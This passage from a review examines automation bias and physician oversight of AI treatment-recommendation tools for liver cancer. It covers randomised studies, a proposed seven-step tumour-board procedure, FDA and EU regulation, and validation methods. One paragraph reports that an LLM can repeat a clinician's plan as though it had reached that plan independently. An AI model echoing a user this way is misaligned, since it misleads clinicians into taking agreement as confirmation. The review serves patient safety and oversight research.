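In newer trials, researchers plant errors in an LLM's advice so that they know in advance which advice is wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned such a trial with ChatGPT-4o in *Trust or Verify?*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how they ran it in Pakistan between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned physicians who had already received AI training to flawed or error-free advice, and using the LLM was voluntary. Because assignment was random, differences in the physicians' skill should not explain a difference in accuracy between the groups. The review for psychologists cites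 a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias, relying on an advanced LLM even when it was wrong.

Experience seems to help physicians keep their judgement independent. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared two levels of radiology training in a randomised experiment with invented breast imaging cases. More training was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09), but the sample was small and participants read descriptions instead of images. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a prospective study of rare blood diseases, found that LLM suggestions helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

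Wrong output does not always do this much damage. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial with 5,264 assisted readings. The model was wrong in 120 of them, and only 12 of those (10%) met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. In some of the other 108, however, the pathologist may have been wrong even without the model.

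Most of these experiments test diagnosis, where researchers can confirm a single right answer, rather than the choice of treatment for HCC. The invented patient may have several acceptable treatments, and his physicians will never see how he would have fared on the others. This makes wrong treatment advice harder to recognise and gives physicians less chance to learn from mistakes. On the other hand, participants in these experiments usually work alone and know that no patient will be harmed, whereas specialists on a tumour board can question each other. The experiments also often include more errors than a real tool would make. They therefore give good reason to expect that wrong advice would mislead some liver specialists, but they cannot show how many.

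A trial of patient management is closer to treatment choice, although it did not test deliberately flawed advice. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In the HCC-STAR study, by contrast, the attending physicians became much faster, but their first choices did not improve.

### How an average gain hides losses

A tool can raise physicians' average accuracy but still lead them to choose the wrong treatment for some patients they would have gotten right on their own. Suppose the tool's advice is right for 79 of 100 patients, and a physician working alone would choose correctly for 67% of those patients and 67% of the other 21. With the tool, the physician chooses correctly for 90% of patients when the advice is right and 30% when it is wrong.

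| Advice | Patients | Right choice alone | Right choice with tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 53 | 71 | +18 |
| Wrong | 21 | 14 | 6 | −8 |
| All | 100 | 67 | 77 | +10 |

Overall accuracy rises by ten points, which would look impressive in a publication. But of the 21 patients who receive wrong advice, about eight get the wrong treatment when their physician would have chosen correctly without the advice.

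The tool gains about 2.3 right choices for each one it loses, but whether that is worthwhile depends on how the errors affect patients. If most gains are changes between ablation and resection for small tumours, while the losses include major surgery on people with failing livers, the harm could outweigh the benefit. Even a much worse tool could also raise average accuracy. With the same accuracies of 90% and 30%, any tool right more than 62% of the time would improve on the physician's 67%.

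The example optimistically assumes that the physician is equally accurate in both groups. Difficult cases tend to mislead both physicians and software, so wrong advice may overturn fewer correct judgements, but physicians are also less able to correct it.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation should let a physician check the advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, an LLM that cites sources for its answers about skin disease. For each of 16 questions, 46 physicians first answered alone, then read CORA's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and gave a final answer.

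With CORA's advice, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. They adopted CORA's advice in 64.3% of the decisions where they had been wrong and CORA was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of those where they had been right and CORA was wrong.

Citations made physicians more likely to follow CORA's advice, whether it was right or wrong. When the advice was right, physicians adopted it in 93 of 121 decisions (77%) if they thought a citation supported it, compared with 17 of 50 (34%) if they did not. When the advice was wrong, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 decisions (35%) if a citation seemed to support CORA, compared with 23 of 25 (92%) if none did.

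Chanda and colleagues did not randomise whether the citations were convincing. The physicians judged for themselves whether a citation supported CORA's answer, and those who already doubted their own answer may have been readier to see support. The estimates for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions. Still, the physicians had a good reason to trust citations. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated the citations found them supportive, and on 66% of the others. But that trust can mislead physicians when a citation seems to support a wrong answer. The invented patient's board, for example, could be misled if a program misread his ECOG score and then cited a genuine guideline passage.

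*AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice. In the study of rare blood diseases, showing more of the LLM's reasoning did not make up for biased output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. HCC-STAR's well-rated reasoning should therefore not count as a safeguard until an experiment shows that physicians use it to catch errors.

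### Whether confidence displays help

A tool could instead show a confidence level with its advice, so that physicians know which advice to check most carefully. Qazi's team tested this in 2026 in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences, which sponsored the trial, the display combined the LLM's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Because physicians saw both together, the trial cannot separate their effects.

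Such a display can help only if the tool is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose the tool in the earlier example is right for 54 of the 60 patients for whom it shows high confidence, and for 25 of the 40 for whom it shows low confidence. It then shows low confidence for 15 of its 21 errors. It shows high confidence for the other six, which may make those errors more convincing.

Physicians may also discount good advice when the tool shows low confidence. Suppose their accuracy with right advice stays at 90% when confidence is high but drops to 80% when it is low. With wrong advice, their accuracy is 20% when confidence is high and 50% when it is low. They then make 48.6 + 20 + 1.2 + 7.5 = 77.3 right choices, almost the same as the 77.4 without the display. But wrong advice turns only about five right choices into wrong ones, instead of eight. A trial that measured only average accuracy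 would show no benefit from the display, although it protects some patients from wrong advice while reducing how often right advice corrects a physician's mistake.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Physicians could also commit to a plan before they open the tool's proposal, so that they have an independent judgement to compare with it. This could also reduce omissions, because a physician who has already noted that the invented patient needs an endoscopy is less likely to forget it when the proposal omits varices. The experiments described here mostly concern wrong advice, so they provide little evidence on omissions.

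Physicians who decide before seeing the AI's answer can still follow wrong advice. In the CORA study, every physician answered first, yet they gave up 15 of 23 right answers when CORA was wrong and a citation seemed to support it. No physicians in that study saw CORA's answer first, so it cannot show whether answering first reduced how often they did this. *AI Consilium* reports that a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, and physicians working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. This does not establish that either order protects better against wrong advice.

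The tool's judgement also has to stay independent of the physician's. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that an LLM can repeat a clinician's diagnosis or plan as though it had reached it independently. If the physician writes "plan: TACE" in the invented patient's notes and the tool then recommends TACE, the agreement may add no new evidence. The physician should therefore record their first decision where the tool cannot read it.

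Recording both decisions also lets a hospital count the errors the tool corrects and the right choices it overturns. Cui and colleagues collected each physician's choices with and without HCC-STAR, so they could publish these counts for the cases where the tool was wrong. With only about 12 such cases, the counts would be imprecise but more informative about automation bias than the attendings' average.

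## Organising physician oversight

Committing to a plan before seeing the AI tool's advice protects a physician's judgement, but it does not correct a wrong albumin value or reveal that the model has had no data on similar patients. A board needs a separate check for each of these problems and a named person to carry it out.

Some boards already have a routine that could include such checks. *Optimizing Liver Cancer Care Through BCLC Principles* describes the BCLC group's weekly meeting in Barcelona. Staff circulate a list of patients with summaries 48 to 72 hours ahead, and radiologists review every scan before the meeting. Afterwards, the group files a report in each patient's electronic record, and specialist nurses contact the patients. This routine doesn't involve AI, but someone could use the two or three days before the meeting to compare a program's inputs with the record.

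### Seven steps for a tumour board

The procedure proposed below responds to the failures in the studies of these tools. No trial appears to have tested it as a whole, and its times are rough assumptions.

| Step | Who does it | Failure it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the inputs against the scan, laboratory record and latest clinic letter | Radiologist for the scan, nurse for the rest | Misread notes, bad outlines, old blood tests | 5 minutes per patient |
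| Compare the patient with those behind the model | Hepatologist | Extrapolation to unfamiliar patients | 2 minutes per patient, and some get no advice |
| Record the board's provisional choice | Chair | Physicians adopting the advice as their starting point | 1 minute per patient |
| Reveal the advice to everyone at once | Coordinator | One member seeing it early and steering the others | 1 minute per patient |
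| Discuss any disagreement | Whole board | Errors in either choice | 5 minutes per disagreement |
| Write down the reason for the final choice | Treating physician | Unexplained changes of plan | 1 minute per patient |
| Review outcomes | A physician from outside the board | Repeated errors that no single case reveals | Half a day every three months |

The input check works only if the physicians and the tool get their facts separately, so a person should write each pre-meeting summary from the original record. If the program writes the summaries from the notes it has already processed, a fact it misread also reaches the board. The board and the tool may then choose the same wrong treatment, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

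To compare the patient with those in the model's training data, the hepatologist needs a short profile of that data covering the cause of liver disease, tumour size, stage, earlier treatment and country. The hypothetical patient would not match the patients used for SELECTION, the model for choosing between TACE and HAIC, because nearly all of them had hepatitis B and larger tumours. In that case, the board should not open the tool, because advice is probably harder to ignore once everyone has read it.

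The provisional choice should include any reservations. For example, "TACE, with an endoscopy first if he later needs bevacizumab" gives the board more to compare with the tool's advice than "TACE" does. The reason for the final choice should be specific enough for a reviewer to assess, so it should explain why the treatment suits the patient rather than state only that the tool agreed.

For the outcome review, a hospital needs to know about complications as well as deaths. The Barcelona group uses an internal system called Gomet, which sends an alert whenever one of the group's patients visits the emergency department or is admitted to hospital, and a team member reviews the alerts every day. A hospital with a similar system could link each alert to the board's recorded decision. If a patient bled two weeks after starting bevacizumab, the reviewer could then check whether the tool had ignored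 a low platelet count.

If a board discusses 20 patients a week and disagrees with the tool about seven, the assumed times for these steps add up to 140 minutes of preparation, 75 extra minutes in the meeting and 20 minutes of writing. With eight people in the room, the extra meeting time alone takes up ten working hours. The attendings who used HCC-STAR saved about half a minute per case, but they did none of these checks. A board that does not have time for the checks would do better to consult the tool about fewer patients than to skip them.

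### One wrong input

Suppose the radiologist's report on the invented patient includes the phrase "no clear evidence of portal vein thrombosis", but the program records a thrombosis. It treats the clot as tumour in the vein, moves him from stage B to stage C, and recommends atezolizumab with bevacizumab. The radiologist who checks the inputs sees "vascular invasion: yes", knows the vein is open, and corrects the entry. The coordinator reruns the program before the meeting.

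Suppose the radiologist is on leave and nobody checks whether the tool has read the scan correctly. Comparing the patient with the training patients does not reveal the error, because many of them had tumour in the portal vein. The board looks at the scan and provisionally chooses TACE. When the coordinator reveals the tool's advice, the chair asks which input led to a different answer. The radiologist covering the meeting finds portal vein tumour on the tool's list of inputs and reopens the portal venous images, which show contrast filling the vein. The board keeps its choice, and the treating physician records the misreading. Three months later, the reviewer finds the same error in two other patients and reports it to the developer.

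The outcome could have been different if the coordinator had used the program's summary in the meeting papers. The board might have read about a thrombosis and chosen drugs without examining the vein closely. Because the tool's recommendation would have matched, nobody would have had a reason to look again. The patient would have missed his default treatment and perhaps received bevacizumab while he had undiagnosed varices. The input check therefore has to come first and cover every patient, including those for whom the board and the tool recommend the same treatment.

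### Using GO, CONSIDER and NO-GO to settle disagreements

A board that compares only its first choice with the tool's can see, for example, that it chose TACE and the tool recommended drugs, but not why. BCLC 2026 includes three categories that can show more precisely where they disagree. As *From algorithm to dialogue* explains, GO means that an option has a clear goal, robust safety evidence and a favourable balance of benefit and risk, that the patient's liver and general condition are good enough, and that the hospital can deliver the treatment. CONSIDER applies when the patient is only marginally eligible, has risks that the team could reduce, lacks some necessary information or might suit an approved trial. NO-GO covers absolute contraindications, a high risk of decompensation, other uncontrolled illness, care that the patient cannot reach or afford, and treatments without robust safety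 evidence. Physicians should avoid NO-GO options outside approved trials.

BCLC intended these categories for treatment options, not for AI advice, but a board could grade each option itself and then compare its grades with the tool's. With the wrong portal vein entry, the grades for the invented patient might look like this:

| Option | Tool | Board | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACE | NO-GO: tumour in portal vein | GO: vein open, liver function preserved | Portal venous images |
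| Atezolizumab with bevacizumab | GO | CONSIDER: possible varices | Endoscopy |
| Transplant | NO-GO: tumour in portal vein | CONSIDER: tumour too large unless treatment shrinks it | Portal venous images, then his response to TACE |
| Resection | NO-GO: tumour in portal vein | NO-GO: tumours in both lobes, probable portal hypertension | No disagreement on the grade |

Two of the three disagreements come from the portal vein, so the board knows to check it first. The third exists because nobody has done an endoscopy, and more discussion can't settle it. The resection row shows that two grades can match even when the reasons for them differ and one of those reasons is false.

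Other disagreements concern evidence or values. If the tool grades TACE as CONSIDER because of his ALBI score and the board grades it as GO, both grades rest on the same facts but reflect different judgements of how much risk his liver can take. The categories do not resolve this because, in Weiskirchen and Lonardo's account, they have no numerical cut-offs. A risk of decompensation that one hepatologist calls "high" may be acceptable to another. The two commentators also list prospective evaluation of decisions made with CUSE as a research priority, so the benefit of this structure is still unproven.

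### When a tool should abstain

A tool should give no recommendation if an essential input is missing, if two inputs contradict each other, or if the patient falls outside the group researchers tested it on. It should also give none if too few similar patients had one of the treatments, or if the predicted difference between treatments is smaller than its likely error. HCC-STAR, for example, should have withheld its ranking for the man with contradictory clotting results until someone repeated the test.

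The rules for when the tool abstains should not depend only on the model's own confidence. A network can assign a probability of 90% to a patient unlike any in its training data, because the calculation always produces a number. Simple checks outside the model are more dependable, such as a list of required inputs, permitted ranges and a count of comparable patients. The tool should also give its reason for abstaining, such as "No recommendation: previous TACE", because the board could take a blank screen to mean that the program found no problem.

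Abstaining makes a tool look more accurate, so a board should ask how often it happens. Suppose a tool would be right for 79 of 100 patients. If it abstains for 30 patients, 17 of whom it would have got right, it is right for 62 of the remaining 70, or 89%. The higher figure is useful for those 70 patients, but the board has to manage the other 30, who are likely to be the difficult ones, without the tool's help.

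### Why the tool should not choose the board's cases

A hospital that cannot discuss every patient at a board meeting may want software to pick out those who need one. Celsa and colleagues suggest that PHENO-RAG could help identify complex cases, although it was correct about whether a patient needed board discussion in only 66.9% of cases. Their aim is reasonable, but a single misreading can both produce a wrong treatment proposal and keep the patient off the board's list.

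To estimate roughly the size of the problem, suppose a tool makes a serious error in 20 of 200 patients a year, and the board catches 70% of the errors in the cases it discusses. If the board discusses every patient, it misses six errors. If it skips the half of patients the tool rates as simple, and the errors are spread evenly, all ten errors in the skipped group go uncaught, plus three in the other group, for a total of 13. If 15 of the 20 errors make the patient look simple, so that the board skips those cases, the total is 16 or 17.

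Software can still help with the board's discussion list if it can only add patients or suggest a longer discussion. Physicians should set the rules for leaving patients out and base them on facts that a person has confirmed. The board can also review a random sample of the patients it did not discuss. If 5% of these patients' plans contain a serious error, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

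### What patients should know and contribute

Patients should know that a program contributed to the discussion, what information it used, whether researchers tested it on people with similar liver disease, and whether the board agreed with it. In the invented case, the physician could tell the patient that the program suggested drugs because it misread his scan report, and that the board checked his portal vein and recommends TACE. A predicted survival would be less useful to him without this context, because he would not know whether it came from people like him, or that it does not measure how much one treatment adds over another.

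The board needs to know the patient's preferences before it grades the options. The BCLC group developed CUSE with help from patient focus groups and family interviews, and Reig and colleagues make the goal of treatment its first step. In Barcelona, the nurses call after the meeting. An earlier call could find out whether he would accept a transplant and the wait for it, how far he can travel, and how he weighs longer survival against time in hospital. If he can't get to the hospital for regular infusions, atezolizumab with bevacizumab becomes NO-GO for him, even if it suits his tumour.

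Most of the tools predict tumour response or survival, so their rankings do not reflect patients' preferences. Suppose a tool predicts three-year survival of 42% with one treatment and 39% with another that requires fewer hospital stays. The second could be the right choice for a patient who wants to spend less time in hospital, even if both predictions are exact. The physician should record the patient's preference as the reason, so that the outcome review does not count the choice as a mistake by the board or the tool. The team should ask about preferences again at each review, because experiencing a treatment may change the patient's answer.

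### What US law requires

In the United States, whether a tool needs authorisation depends first on whether it is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it decides this in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but it interprets a law Congress passed in 2016. According to a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, the current version dates from 29 January and replaced one from 6 January.

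Decision-support software falls outside device regulation only if it meets all four conditions that FDA (2026) describes. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information such as test results, reports and guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without dictating it. It must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

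A program that analyses a CT or MRI scan fails the first condition, even if it only measures a nodule. SELECTION would therefore be a device, as would any radiomics model intended for clinical use. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, so a language model that works from reports and notes, as PHENO-RAG and HCC-STAR do, could escape regulation if it met the other conditions. The distinction depends on the input, not on how much harm wrong advice could do. If two programs both wrongly recommended bevacizumab for the invented patient, only the one that analysed his scan would automatically be a device.

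FDA also considers the form of the advice, accepting a prioritised list of treatments but not a specific directive. However, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this a significant departure from the 2022 guidance, which required more than one recommendation. The change may not help a tool that answers only "TACE" for the invented patient, because he has several reasonable options.

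For software to meet the condition on independent review, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how it works, which patients supplied the data and how well it performed in validation. The output should also flag missing or unexpected inputs. A board could ask for the same information before buying any tool, since the first two steps of the procedure require most of it.

FDA's account of automation bias covers both commission and omission errors. The agency argues that urgency worsens the bias, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the condition on independent review. Cooley objects that the agency supports its concern with only one article, a 2004 paper on aeronautics. Experiments on physicians provide better support, but they also suggest that FDA puts too much weight on urgency. Attendings in the HCC-STAR study spent an average of 27 seconds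 on each case, even though a tumour board has days to review a recommendation.

The rules for language models may change. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering grading risk by how much a device does on its own and by the consequences of a wrong output. The agency might also assess devices somewhat as medical schools assess clinicians, first testing their knowledge and safety, then confirming their performance in clinical conditions. The discussion paper creates no new requirements, but an FDA official has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

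### What EU law requires

The EU has no equivalent exemption for software that works only from text. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a program that its maker intends for treatment decisions about individual patients is generally a device. Rule 11 puts such software in class IIa or higher. It belongs in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that chooses between resection, TACE and drugs for HCC could plausibly fall in class IIb or III. All three classes require an assessment by an independent body before sale.

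That requirement also makes an AI device "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article prescribes a method. A hospital could comply without asking physicians to decide before they see the advice, so the seven steps go further than the law.

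These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due in August 2027, but the EU postponed them in the Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026. The new date for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices, is 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

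The Act will require organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems help to make decisions about them. This duty covers a list of uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Whether the invented patient is told about the tool may therefore depend on the hospital's own policy and on national law.

### Authorised products and BCLC-CUSE.AI

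As of October 2026, no product appears to have US or EU authorisation to recommend a treatment for HCC. Authorisation to detect or measure liver lesions would not cover such a recommendation. US hospitals may nevertheless have software that recommends treatments, because a text-based program that meets FDA's four conditions needs no authorisation.

Syfrah, a website that reproduces trial registrations, lists a prospective study (NCT07538882) of an AI model that helps physicians stage HCC and choose a treatment. The study will compare how physicians from different levels of hospital perform with and without the model. Its balanced crossover design should avoid the practice effect in the HCC-STAR study.

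Specialists may find BCLC-CUSE.AI, a tool the BCLC group is planning, the easiest to accept. Weiskirchen and Lonardo expect it to combine trial evidence with the details of each case, and say it may support tumour boards if its data sources, limitations and the responsibility for decisions remain explicit. The group seems to have published no design, training data or test results, and Clínic Barcelona's announcement of CUSE does not mention the tool.

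## Testing whether the tool improves care

Even when a regulator has authorised a tool and a board checks every input, no one may know whether patients do better because of it. Several kinds of study can help answer that question, and those that support stronger claims generally cost more.

| Study | What a good result supports | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | The predictions hold for patients at other hospitals | TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI |
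| Net benefit at a threshold | Acting on the predictions could beat treating everyone alike | TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI |
| Silent running | The tool works on current patients and live records | TRIPOD+AI |
| Supervised early use | Physicians can use it without obvious harm | DECIDE-AI |
| Randomised comparison | Patients do better with it than without it | CONSORT-AI |
| Monitoring | It still works | None of these four |

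### Calibration at another hospital

External validation usually comes first because it needs only existing records. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, covers what researchers should report about a prediction model, including who will use it and for which decision, where the data came from, how they handled missing values, and how well calibrated the model is. PROBAST+AI, from 2025, helps readers judge whether a study's patients, predictors, outcome or analysis could have biased its results. A paper can report every TRIPOD+AI item and still rate poorly on PROBAST+AI, for instance because the model was tested on only 26 patients.

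Many prognostic models for HCC lack a sound check of calibration, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*. The tables in the review by Lei and colleagues give an AUROC or C-index for all 26 of the recent TACE and ablation models they cover, but no calibration results.

In a hypothetical example, a model predicts a patient's risk of liver failure within three months of TACE. Its developers' hospital and a new hospital each treat 1,000 patients with the same mix of predicted risks.

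| Predicted risk | Patients at each hospital | Liver failure, developers' hospital | Liver failure, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 25 (5%) | 50 (10%) |
| 15% | 300 | 45 (15%) | 90 (30%) |
| 40% | 200 | 80 (40%) | 120 (60%) |

The AUROC is 0.75 at both hospitals because the model ranks patients equally well. But at the new hospital, 260 patients develop liver failure and the model predicts only 150. If the hypothetical patient were in the middle group there, his physician would tell him his risk was 15% when it was 30%. The new hospital's patients might have weaker livers in ways the model's inputs do not capture, or the hospital might record liver failure more thoroughly.

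This error is easy to correct. Adding 0.8 to every patient's log-odds changes the three predictions to about 10%, 28% and 60%. But the hospital needs enough local outcomes to estimate that correction. A common rule of thumb is at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it. The multicentre test of the MRI model for atezolizumab plus bevacizumab had only 18 responders.

### Net benefit at one threshold

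Whether the miscalibration changes anyone's treatment depends on the risk threshold at which the board acts. Suppose the board replaces TACE with drugs when the predicted risk of liver failure is at least 20%. Net benefit is again TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t), but TP is now the number of patients at or above the threshold who would develop liver failure after TACE, and FP is the number at or above it who would not. At 20%, t/(1 − t) is 0.25, so the board is willing to switch up to four patients needlessly to spare one from liver failure.

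At the new hospital, the original model puts only the 200 patients in the top group above the threshold:

120/1,000 − (80/1,000) × 0.25 = 0.100

After recalibration, the middle group also crosses the threshold, and the net benefit rises to 0.210 − 0.290 × 0.25 = 0.138. Switching every patient to drugs would give 0.260 − 0.740 × 0.25 = 0.075, and switching nobody would give 0. The original model is therefore better than no model, but recalibrating it adds as much net benefit as finding another 38 future liver failures per 1,000 patients with no extra needless switches.

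The comparison is valid only within one hospital. At the developers' hospital, where the calibration is perfect, the net benefit is just 0.050 because liver failure is less common there. Net benefit also counts each of these switches as a liver failure prevented, although some patients would develop liver failure on drugs too.

*Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* describes a careful comparison of ways to predict who would develop HCC, rather than ways to choose treatment. The analysis included 4,867 patients with cirrhosis from three prospective surveillance cohorts and reported calibration and decision curves as well as discrimination. Decision trees, random forests and deep neural networks did not significantly outperform established scores based on ordinary regression.

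### Groups to test separately

A model can be well calibrated overall but inaccurate for particular groups. Suppose it predicts a 30% risk for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have the event. If those 30 include 22 of the 80 patients with viral hepatitis and eight of the 20 with metabolic liver disease, the real risks are 27.5% and 40%. A model developed mostly in people with hepatitis B could misestimate the invented patient's risk in this way even if its published calibration looked excellent.

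Researchers can study metabolic disease directly. Lei and colleagues describe a survival model built from 636 TACE patients with type 2 diabetes at four centres. In external validation, its AUROC was 0.86 for one-year survival and 0.80 for three-year survival. The model fits the hypothetical patient more closely than most alternatives do, but it won't necessarily suit everyone with steatotic liver disease.

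The tool should be tested separately in Child-Pugh B patients because a treatment that controls the tumour can still cause fatal liver failure in them. The data also include few of these patients. If 10 of 40 have an event, the 95% confidence interval for their risk runs from about 14% to 40%, which is too wide to confirm or reject most predictions. Researchers should still publish that interval, since a tumour board might otherwise assume the overall result applies to these patients.

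Access to transplantation affects survival even when the first treatment is the same. Suppose 30% of the patients in a model's training data had a transplant after TACE, and five-year survival was 75% with a transplant and 35% without. Overall survival would be 47%. In a region where only 5% get a transplant and nothing else differs, it would be 37%. The model would overstate survival after TACE there by ten percentage points, and the cause would not appear in patients' blood tests or scans.

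### Models trained before immunotherapy

*A New Conception About Individualized Treatment Allocation for HCC* (2023), from the Second Affiliated Hospital of Air Force Military Medical University, is the protocol for a machine-learning study of resection and TACE. The researchers screened the records of 5,816 patients who had one of these treatments at 15 Chinese hospitals between January 2010 and October 2021. For most of that period, patients whose cancer progressed after TACE would have had sorafenib or a similar drug, whereas many would now have an immunotherapy combination.

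Newer drugs can change the comparison between treatments as well as each prediction. Suppose that in the old data 70% of patients survived three years after resection and 50% after TACE, and that newer drugs raise these figures to 74% and 60%. Survival improves more after TACE because more of those patients go on to need drugs. The advantage of resection falls from 20 percentage points to 14, but a model trained on the old data would still predict 20. For a patient with a high surgical risk, that error could be enough to make the model recommend the wrong treatment.

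Researchers can detect this problem by training the model on data from earlier years and testing it on the latest ones, but only after a delay. In October 2026, for example, three-year survival results can be complete only for patients treated by October 2023. Researchers can check predictions of liver failure at three months or tumour response much sooner, and large errors in either suggest that the survival predictions may also be out of date.

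### Silent running on new patients

In silent running, the tool processes current patients' data, but nobody treating them sees its advice. Old research databases are usually cleaner than live records, so this is often the first test of whether scans and blood results reach the tool before the treatment meeting. It also shows how often the tool gives no recommendation.

Gesundheitsindustrie BW, a German health-industry site, reports that HemaGuide, an AI tool for blood cancers, ran alongside physicians for a month without influencing them and matched just under 83% of their decisions. Agreement had been nearly 82% in 555 past cases from an independent university hospital, so it did not obviously drop with live patients.

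The closest equivalent in liver cancer is ADBoard, a system that extracts facts from hospital records and recommends a treatment. Ng, Oehring and colleagues (2023), in *Concordance of a decision algorithm and multidisciplinary team meetings*, set out a plan to test it on 1,200 patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin. They call the study a randomised controlled trial, but every patient receives a recommendation from the ordinary board. ADBoard processes a random half of the cases immediately after the meeting, and its advice does not affect care. The design therefore cannot show whether ADBoard helps patients. Running the program on all 1,200 cases would give twice as many comparisons with the board's recommendations.

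The main target in Ng and colleagues' study is a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.75 between the tool's recommendations and the board's, sorted into five categories. At the category frequencies they expect, chance agreement would be 24%, so a kappa of 0.75 means the tool matches the board in about 81% of cases. One category combines resection with transplantation, so confusing the two operations would not lower the tool's score. The study also includes bile duct cancer, gallbladder cancer and bowel cancer that has spread to the liver, so the overall result could be good even if the tool's advice on HCC were weak.

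Other parts of the plan are more useful. Ng and colleagues will run the same cases through ADBoard several times to see whether its advice changes. When the board and the program disagree, experts will judge the case at a separate meeting, typically within four weeks, using any information that has arrived since. The program will mark each fact it fills in and attach the source document, which makes the inputs faster to check.

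The study seems to have stalled. Its registration on Syfrah, last updated in August 2023, gives July 2025 as the planned completion date, but ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Therapeutic Assistance and Decision-making Algorithms in Hepatobiliary Tumor Boards* still lists the study as not yet enrolling. No results appear to have come out.

### Supervised early use

Once a tool has run silently without serious failures, a few physicians can use it on real patients while someone watches for errors. Under DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting studies at this stage, researchers should describe the users and their training, how the tool fitted into their work, how often they didn't follow its advice, every malfunction and harm, and any change to the software during the study. A study of 50 patients at one hospital is too small to show whether the tool improves survival, but it could show that physicians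 stopped opening the scan, or that the program failed whenever a letter arrived as a photograph.

Studies should report results separately for specialists and less experienced physicians. In the liver pathology experiment, pathologists who specialized in digestive diseases were 95% accurate without the software, compared with about 84% for other pathologists, so the software had less room to improve the specialists' accuracy.

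A study at Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, registered as NCT07538882, addresses this question before live use. According to Syfrah, it includes 12 physicians, four of them from primary or secondary hospitals, and 108 newly diagnosed patients. One group of six physicians judges 54 cases alone, then the other 54 with an AI model. The other group does the same with the two sets of cases swapped, so no physician sees the same patient twice. However, both groups work unaided first, so the practice they gain still biases the comparison in the model's favour.

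The main outcome is average accuracy over four tasks, judged by an expert panel. The tasks appear to be staging under three systems and choosing a treatment. If so, better staging alone could make the study a success. The study also excludes patients with missing tests or earlier treatment, who are among those a weak tool is most likely to get wrong. When the study's record was last updated in April, the study was still recruiting and was due to finish in May 2026. No results appear to have come out.

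### How many deaths a trial needs

Only a comparison of care with and without the tool can show that it lengthens lives, and randomisation is the best protection against confounding. The size of such a trial depends mainly on how many patients die, because survivors provide little information about which group dies faster. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation called Schoenfeld's formula is

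deaths = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. HR is the hazard ratio and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the tool changes treatment in 20% of patients and cuts the hazard of death by 30% in those patients. A trial of only those patients would have a hazard ratio of 0.70 and would need about 250 deaths (31.4/0.127).

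If the trial includes everyone, the other 80% of patients have the same treatment in both groups and a hazard ratio of 1. Averaging the logarithms gives 0.2 × (−0.357) = −0.071, which corresponds to an overall hazard ratio of 0.93. Because this effect is a fifth as large, the trial must record 25 times as many deaths, or about 6,200.

These are rough estimates, based on the assumptions that the hazard ratio stays constant over time and that patients whose treatment changes die at about the same rate as the others. Averaging the hazards instead of their logarithms gives an overall hazard ratio of 0.94, and the trial would then require about 8,200 deaths. With either method, if 60% of patients die during follow-up, randomising everyone requires more than 10,000 patients, compared with 342 in TALENTACE, the trial of added drugs after TACE.

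### Randomising only the disagreements

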